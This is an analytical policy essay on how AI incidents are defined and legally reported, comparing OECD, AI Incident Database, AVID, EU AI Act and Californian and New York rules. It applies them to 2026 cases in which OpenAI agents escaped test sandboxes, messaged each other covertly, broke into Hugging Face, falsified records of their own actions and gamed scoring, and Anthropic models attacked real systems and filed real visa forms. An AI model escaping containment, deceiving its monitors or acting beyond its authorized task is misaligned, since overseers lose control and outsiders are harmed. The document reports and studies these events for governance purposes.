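Later OECD work has kept both definitions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats them and proposes a standard set of 29 items for incident reports, seven of them mandatory. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the same two terms.

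One mandatory item is how the AI system relates to the incident. The possible answers explain "directly or indirectly" better than the 2024 paper did. A system is directly involved if it is the main cause, contributes to the harm or fails to act, as when a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions. It is indirectly involved if people rely on it too much, misuse it, or make mistakes in building or operating it, or if it works as intended but breaks the law. Several answers can apply to one incident.

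The item on severity is less helpful because its options (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster) combine how bad the harm is with whether it has happened yet. A hazard that could kill thousands of people may deserve more attention than an incident that cost one person $50, but someone who searches only for incidents will miss the hazard.

The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents and hazards from the news. In December 2026, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still gave the 2024 definitions. The monitor uses language models to label each news event and each article about it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the labels differ, the monitor uses the most common label among the articles. This is a doubtful way to establish harm, because one article may report an injury that the others missed.

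### The AI Incident Database's criteria

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the editors record what public sources report and do not investigate every claim.

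Before creating an incident record, editors ask five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can they identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This test is probably narrower than the OECD's. If a doctor has already chosen the wrong treatment and an AI tool then agrees, editors would probably leave the case out, because the patient would have received the same treatment anyway. Under the OECD's wording, someone could argue that the tool contributed indirectly by making the doctor more confident.

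The two organizations also differ on training data. The OECD's copyright example could be an AI incident, but Atherton and McGregor exclude events whose only connection to AI is the collection of training data.

The OECD and the AI Incident Database differ most clearly on near misses. The database counts a near miss as an incident if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. If a nurse notices a chatbot's wrong dose just before giving it to a patient, the database could count the case as an incident because the nurse is outside the system, while the OECD would call it a hazard.

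The AI Incident Database has a second category, "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected. A paper that describes a theoretical attack on a type of model is an issue, and an unexploited security weakness generally is too. The database proposed this category after its editors had worked through more than 2,000 incident reports.

Atherton and McGregor count a chatbot outage as an incident only if it has a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. An outage that only keeps thousands of people from using the chatbot for an afternoon doesn't qualify.

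### A database of failures instead of events

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, catalogs the ways AI systems fail, whether or not the failures have harmed anyone. It now covers general-purpose AI and the tools and applications built on it, according to AVID's *Database*. Its records are either reports, which describe one occurrence with evidence, or vulnerabilities, which describe failures that keep recurring. For example, an older vulnerability record concerns gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased. Two reports support it, each measuring the bias in a different context.

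AVID classifies reports by the strength of their evidence:

| Type of report | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Issue | One sample or a handful |
| Advisory | A qualitative assessment of several cases |
| Measurement | Data and a metric |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical |

AVID uses the word "issue" differently from the AI Incident Database. In AVID, an issue is a failure that somebody has observed only once or a few times. The organizers of the DEF CON trial also treated isolated failures differently, paying less for a single bad answer than for a measured failure rate.

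AVID uses "vulnerability" more broadly than the CVE Program does. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* explains that AVID's original categories were security, ethics and performance, so bias or unreliability in a model can count as a vulnerability. The 2026 update added 277 reports, including jailbreaks, results from automated tests and CVE entries for ordinary software. It added no vulnerability records, because people in the field do not yet agree on what an AI vulnerability is.

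AVID therefore partly covers bias and unreliability, which the CVE catalog leaves out. But a newly discovered bias will have no shared identifier until AVID resumes adding vulnerability records.

### Three tests for an incident

Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident has occurred only if something happened, someone or something was harmed, and an AI system contributed to the harm. Whether the system has a flaw is a separate question, which depends on how it behaves compared with how it should. The cases below differ in which of these conditions they meet and in whether the system has a flaw.

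| Case | Did something happen? | Was there harm? | Did AI contribute to harm? | Does the AI system have a flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A police officer uses a license-plate reader to track a woman | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| A ranking model is biased, but nobody has used it (example B) | No | No | No | Yes |
| A robot moves abnormally and shuts itself down | Yes | No | No | Probably |
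| Thieves steal data meant for AI training by using a stolen office password | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first case is a real one, Incident 1697, which appeared on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. A former officer in Costa Mesa, California, reportedly used the system to follow a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. He pleaded guilty to illegally accessing confidential police databases. Nothing in the record's title suggests that the system misread any plates.

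The officer's misuse of the system doesn't by itself prove a flaw, because an officer who is allowed to search for plates can lie about his reason, and no design will catch every lie. It is still reasonable to fault the access controls for letting him run searches unrelated to his work, and that might count as a flaw under FLARE-AI's policy test.

The last case in the table is hypothetical and shows why the third test is necessary. It involves an AI company or project and harm to people, but the thieves would have succeeded in the same way if the data had been payroll records.

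### From an error rate to a harmed client

In example A, the chatbot had a tendency to invent cases before anyone was affected by it. Under the 2024 proposal by Cattell and colleagues, that tendency is either an expected error or a flaw, depending on what the vendor has disclosed or promised.

Then ChatGPT gave Schwartz the invented decisions. That was an event, but it would have been harmless if he had looked the cases up and deleted them. Atherton and McGregor say that an invented citation in a private draft, if someone catches it before use, is normally a product error or an issue.

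Mata's side then filed the brief. Under the database's rules, an invented citation becomes an incident when it enters a "consequential legal workflow", such as a court filing, and the database normally uses the filing date as the incident date. Fairly modest harm can be enough, so a filing that the lawyers later correct may still qualify because it has burdened the court and the other side.

The OECD's definition is harder to apply at this stage because its list of harms doesn't include wasted court time. It does include financial harm, so the fine on the lawyers would count, as would any extra legal fees. The harm to Mata himself is less certain. The AI Incident Database lists him as a harmed party, and a client is worse off with a brief that rests on invented cases, but it is hard to say how much he lost because of them.

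The biased ranking in example B and the jailbreak in example C are hazards under the OECD's definition and issues in the AI Incident Database, because neither has yet harmed anyone. AVID could accept a report of the jailbreak, and also of the biased ranking if the model that produced it is built on general-purpose AI. The email leak in example D is an incident for both the OECD and the AI Incident Database, because an outsider has violated the user's privacy. AVID could record the weakness that allowed it.

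### Why incident counts do not measure flaws

One flaw can produce many incidents, and their number depends on how people use the system. Suppose lawyers ask a chatbot 100,000 questions in a year, and 1 percent of its answers contain an invented case. If the lawyers catch 95 percent of these 1,000 bad answers, 50 reach a court. The next year, the vendor halves the error rate, but the lawyers ask four times as many questions. The chatbot now gives 2,000 bad answers. If the lawyers still catch 95 percent, 100 reach a court, so the number of incidents doubles even though the model has improved.

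An incident can also involve several flaws. In example D, the model obeys hidden text that it should have ignored, and the application lets it send mail without the user's approval. A filter that should have blocked the message may have failed too. Fixing only the approval step might have prevented the leak.

Record-keeping rules also affect the counts. The AI Incident Database puts all reports about one event under a single incident number, so a later fine does not create a second incident. It calls a separate event a "variant" if the same system causes similar harm in a similar way. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a court fines a lawyer weeks after a filing, the fine could therefore appear there as a new incident.

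Counts of flaw reports have the opposite weakness, because they depend on how much testing people do. A model that nobody has tested might have no reports, even if it is worse than a model with many. AVID has more than 50 reports from 2026 on one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, because an automated scanner ran many tests on it and each test has its own report.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against comparing companies' safety by incident counts without knowing how much people use each company's systems. A company with many products tends to appear more often. The database also probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and events reported in English.

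### What waiting for harm costs and gains

The main problem with waiting for an incident is that the warning comes too late for the first victims. For some flaws, it may not come at all. If employers start using the biased ranking in example B, each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and can't compare it with the others. An auditor could find the bias by testing the model on invented applications before any employer used it.

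The AI Incident Database would accept a case about an identifiable group of applicants, but it treats a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of the database's incidents, also does not capture harm that builds up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation.

A threshold based on harm can also exclude alarming events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, and that California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

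In return, waiting for harm provides facts that people can check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the record includes a dated brief, a list of cases that nobody can find and a court order fining the lawyers. People can agree on these facts without deciding how often it is acceptable for a chatbot to invent a case. A flaw is harder to prove, as the DEF CON participants found.

Requiring harm also keeps out trivial reports. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and the user notices and asks again, there is no harm to record. More than a billion people use AI, so a database that accepted every such error would be impractical to search.

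The facts are not always as clear as in Mata's case. In an older review of 100 entries, the AI Incident Database marked 41 as having caused harm and 15 as near misses. For the other 44, it was unclear or unknown whether there had been harm.

A near miss is a specific event that people can investigate without anyone having been hurt. The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, which continually examines its failures and has cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. The database counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD groups them with hazards. Under the OECD's definition, a narrowly avoided crash therefore has the same label as a theoretical risk. The database's approach seems better for learning from failures, though the OECD's is better for counting actual harm.

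The database's rule about built-in safeguards is harder to defend, because it would usually not count a robot's weekly emergency stops as near misses. A robot that needs its emergency stop every week has a fault that its owner should know about before the stop fails.

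## Incident-reporting laws and the 2026 test-environment escapes

Legislators define incidents more narrowly than the OECD and the AI Incident Database do, because a company that fails to report one can face a fine. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California and New York have since passed their own laws. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organizations' computers, and lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's law applied.

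### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
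- a breach of duties in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The outcome must actually occur. A near miss doesn't qualify, however bad it could have been.

The words "serious" and "irreversible" exclude most everyday harm, but the item on fundamental rights has no such limit, so read literally it could cover a single discriminatory decision. The European Commission proposed a narrower reading in draft guidance in 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, companies would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as discrimination by an AI system used in recruitment.

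The draft guidance interprets "incident or malfunctioning" broadly, to include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behavior, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. Many flaws would therefore count as malfunctions, but a company would have to report one only if it led to a listed outcome.

DLA Piper notes that businesses have criticized many of these terms as vague. "Property" is especially hard to apply to agents that break into computers, because the Act doesn't define the term and an intruder who copies data leaves the original intact.

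### Two reporting duties

Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to rank job applicants. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority in the country where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. Hennis (2026) explains in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that an organization using the system must tell the provider first and then the authority.

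This duty has little practical effect so far. In July 2026, the EU postponed its requirements for the main list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, to 2 December 2027. According to a Council of the EU document from the negotiations, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Related duties may formally apply before then, but they would bind no one.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is already in effect. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office.

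The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 doesn't. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The table shows the deadlines for a first report.

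| What the incident led to | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harm | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement | 15 days |

The Act's own list of outcomes doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so the Code is clearer about the kind of event that occurred in 2026.

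Companies that sign the Code must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases. After a first report, they must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must include the chain of events, the model's role and a root-cause analysis.

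The Code, unlike the Act, also mentions near misses. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) points out that a near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. Companies therefore have to track near misses but don't have to file an incident report for each one.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers.

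### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
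2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Unlike the EU's definition, the fourth category makes a flaw reportable if it is dangerous enough, even if it has caused no harm. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.

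A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), the damage could come from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

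New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's definitions, including the category for deception. The main difference is the reporting deadline. Developers in New York will have 72 hours, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts with the tiered deadlines in California and the EU.

A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would override both states' reporting rules, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

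### Whether the four examples trigger a duty

None of the four examples would trigger a duty under these AI laws in December 2026, though example D could trigger one under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

The invented court decisions in A led to fines and wasted the court's time. These harms are real, but they fall far short of serious harm to health or property, and even further short of California's thresholds.

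Ranking job applicants, as the model in B does, is a high-risk use under the AI Act, but nobody has used the model, so its bias has caused no outcome to report. If many employers used it after December 2027 and rejected qualified applicants because of its biased rankings, the provider would probably have to report this under the draft guidance.

The jailbreak in C hasn't led to any of the listed outcomes either. A developer that signed the Code might have to consider it when reassessing risks. California's deception category doesn't cover it, because a person is deceiving the model, not the other way around.

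The leak in D violates one user's privacy, which is well short of a large-scale infringement of rights. But an outsider caused it by exploiting a vulnerability, which the manufacturer must report if the assistant is part of a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. EU data protection law may also require a notification.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

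According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these restrictions, exchanged messages and reached the internet. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An unreleased OpenAI research model was responsible for most of this, but agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

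Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Agents joined even though they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

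OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions, while METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way.

METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important without saying so. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and the agents were often unreliable.

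### The flaws, the vulnerabilities and the intrusion

The models' misbehavior was a flaw. OpenAI calls it misaligned and identifies four patterns: cheating, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization and adopting other agents' goals. Some of these patterns appeared well before the attack, as agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. The misbehavior clearly meets the FLARE-AI definition of a flaw, because breaking into a stranger's servers violates any plausible policy. The 2024 definition is harder to apply because it compares a model's behavior with its published model card, which an unreleased research model may not have.

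The agents also exploited vulnerabilities, in the CVE Program's sense. Some were in a product that OpenAI used to supply software to its agents, and OpenAI notified the product's maker of one. Others were in Hugging Face's systems. All would have been vulnerabilities even if no AI had found them, and a human attacker could have exploited them too.

One gap in the containment was probably not a vulnerability. According to METR, the software supply product isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, and this is how agents first noticed one another. The product was arguably working as intended, and OpenAI's mistake was relying on it for isolation.

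The intrusion was an incident in both common senses of the word. For Hugging Face's security team it was a break-in, and for people in AI policy it was harm that an AI system did to somebody else.

Each problem needs a different remedy. A patch closes a security hole but leaves the model just as likely to look for another. Retraining may improve the model's behavior, but it doesn't fix the stolen credentials and compromised servers that Hugging Face had to deal with.

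Communication inside OpenAI also failed. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant these observations were. None of the three terms describes this communication failure well, though a good incident report would have to include it.

### Whether the law required a report

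*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's text supports the second claim more clearly than the first.

Nobody died in the July intrusion, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The private data could have included personal information, but OpenAI described it as limited, which does not suggest a large-scale infringement of rights. The remaining possibility is serious harm to property. The agents took control of servers and stole credentials, so Hugging Face presumably had to replace the credentials and check or rebuild the servers. That harm was plausibly serious if a compromised server counts as damaged property, but the incident may not meet the Act's definition if property means only physical things.

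The case for a report is much stronger under the Code of Practice, because OpenAI had signed it and the intrusion was plainly a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day reporting period starts when a company learns that its model was involved, which for OpenAI was 20 July. This perversely benefits companies that monitor their agents badly, because the period starts later for them. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI.

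Whether OpenAI had to report its own failure depended partly on how well Hugging Face had secured its servers. If the agents had escaped in the same way but found no weakness in Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's models and containment would have been just as faulty, but there would have been no harm to report.

Which model was involved may also matter, because the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company has placed on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, the AI Office has a firmer basis for applying Article 55 to OpenAI than if only the unreleased model had taken part in the incident.

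A second episode at OpenAI shows what can fall below the threshold. Its agents had also used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, to exchange messages. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Hennis finds none of the four outcomes in this case, and a comparison with the Act's list supports his conclusion. OpenAI still filed a serious incident report, but the Commission has not disclosed under which provision. The Code may have made filing easier, because it states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

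The California officials who put the Hugging Face incident below the state's reporting threshold were clearly right about the categories that require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The category for deception is a closer call. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the records it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. The exclusion for evaluations might not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system, and it is debatable whether this counts as subverting OpenAI's controls or shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

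### Anthropic's incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

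Anthropic judged its models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. This seems right, since a demolition crew that believes a building is empty should still stop when it hears voices inside. It is less clear that these models had a flaw than that OpenAI's agents did, because OpenAI's agents broke through barriers and knew that they were exceeding their tasks. Anthropic's models were attacking what they had been told was a practice target, over a connection that should not have existed, so one could blame the testers alone. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so California's category for deception would be hard to apply.

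The containment failure would not normally get a CVE number, because it was a configuration error at one company, not a weakness in a product that others use.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a different sort of case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a U.S. government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The model had a flaw, but it exploited no vulnerability, and there was little or no harm. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would normally require Anthropic to report such an event, but it told the government.

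### The Commission's inquiries

In August, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to The Next Web. By early September, it had sent its first reported requests for information under the new powers. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October, the Commission's scientific advisers held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

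*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

In November, the Commission asked for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

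As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. It was still assessing the companies' replies and could open proceedings in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The companies' best defense may be that the AI Act does not apply to these tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Constantin reports that lawyers consider the incidents outside the Act's scope because they happened during testing.

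Article 55 counts against this argument because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc also reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act.

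The exemption has an exception for "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. The exception is therefore of limited help to the Commission when an agent escapes from a simulation into the real world, since the escape is not a planned trial.

A broad exemption could have the odd result that a student who shares a harmless model has legal duties that a company avoids when its unreleased model breaks into someone's servers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish their models and code alongside a paper may lose the exemption and have to meet the same rules as large companies.

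The stronger position is probably that the exemption covers the tests themselves but doesn't excuse a provider from managing the risks those tests create for outsiders. No court has decided the question. If the companies are right, OpenAI's reports to the Commission were voluntary, and Bastians and Herbosch are wrong about the July incident.

### Arguments for a lower threshold

GovAI wants governments to require reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI, where agents first got unintended access to the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. No law required OpenAI to report the access, because nobody had been harmed. A duty to report might have forced the team that noticed the problem to explain it to senior staff, who could have stopped the tests. A report might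 also have prompted other developers to check their own test environments.

Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that without a duty to report incidents, companies decide for themselves what to report, when and how. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

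Reports are also of limited use if nobody investigates. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but not to keep particular evidence or carry out a particular investigation. The EU doesn't require an independent investigation either, according to GovAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that companies log all cases of agent misbehavior and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

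### Arguments for a high threshold

Misbehavior is common, and most of it is trivial. Even an agent's failed search for a shortcut inside its test environment could count as a near miss. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once might have to report hundreds of such cases a day, and regulators would struggle to find the important ones. Near misses are also much harder to recognize and count than deaths or disrupted power grids. The July events could be counted as one near miss, 1,200 or 70,000.

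A duty to report near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them, because the developer that tests most thoroughly would have the most to report and might look the least safe. METR similarly worried that a critical report could make developers less willing to invite outside investigators in future, and it took this into account when drafting and redacting its findings.

Aviation is the usual precedent for near-miss reporting, but it supports only part of GovAI's proposal. *AI incident reporting* attributes the success of the U.S. Aviation Safety Reporting System to its being voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. A mandatory system backed by fines would lack those advantages. GovAI tries to address this concern by proposing trials of a safe harbor for companies that report early and candidly. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains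 Support* describes another option, which is to require reports of the worst events and keep near-miss reports voluntary.

The U.S. government has been moving toward broader reporting. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put an official in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. But the detailed practices that three federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

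Voluntary reporting relies on the companies that have the most to hide, and a duty to report every near miss would flood regulators with trivial reports. It would be better to require a report whenever a model gets past its containment or acts on an outside system without authorization, even if it does no harm. Such an event is specific and verifiable, and it doesn't depend on how well the victim has secured its servers. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the internet access in May, and Anthropic the visa applications. If an agent cheated on a test without leaving its sandbox, the company would record the incident in its own log.
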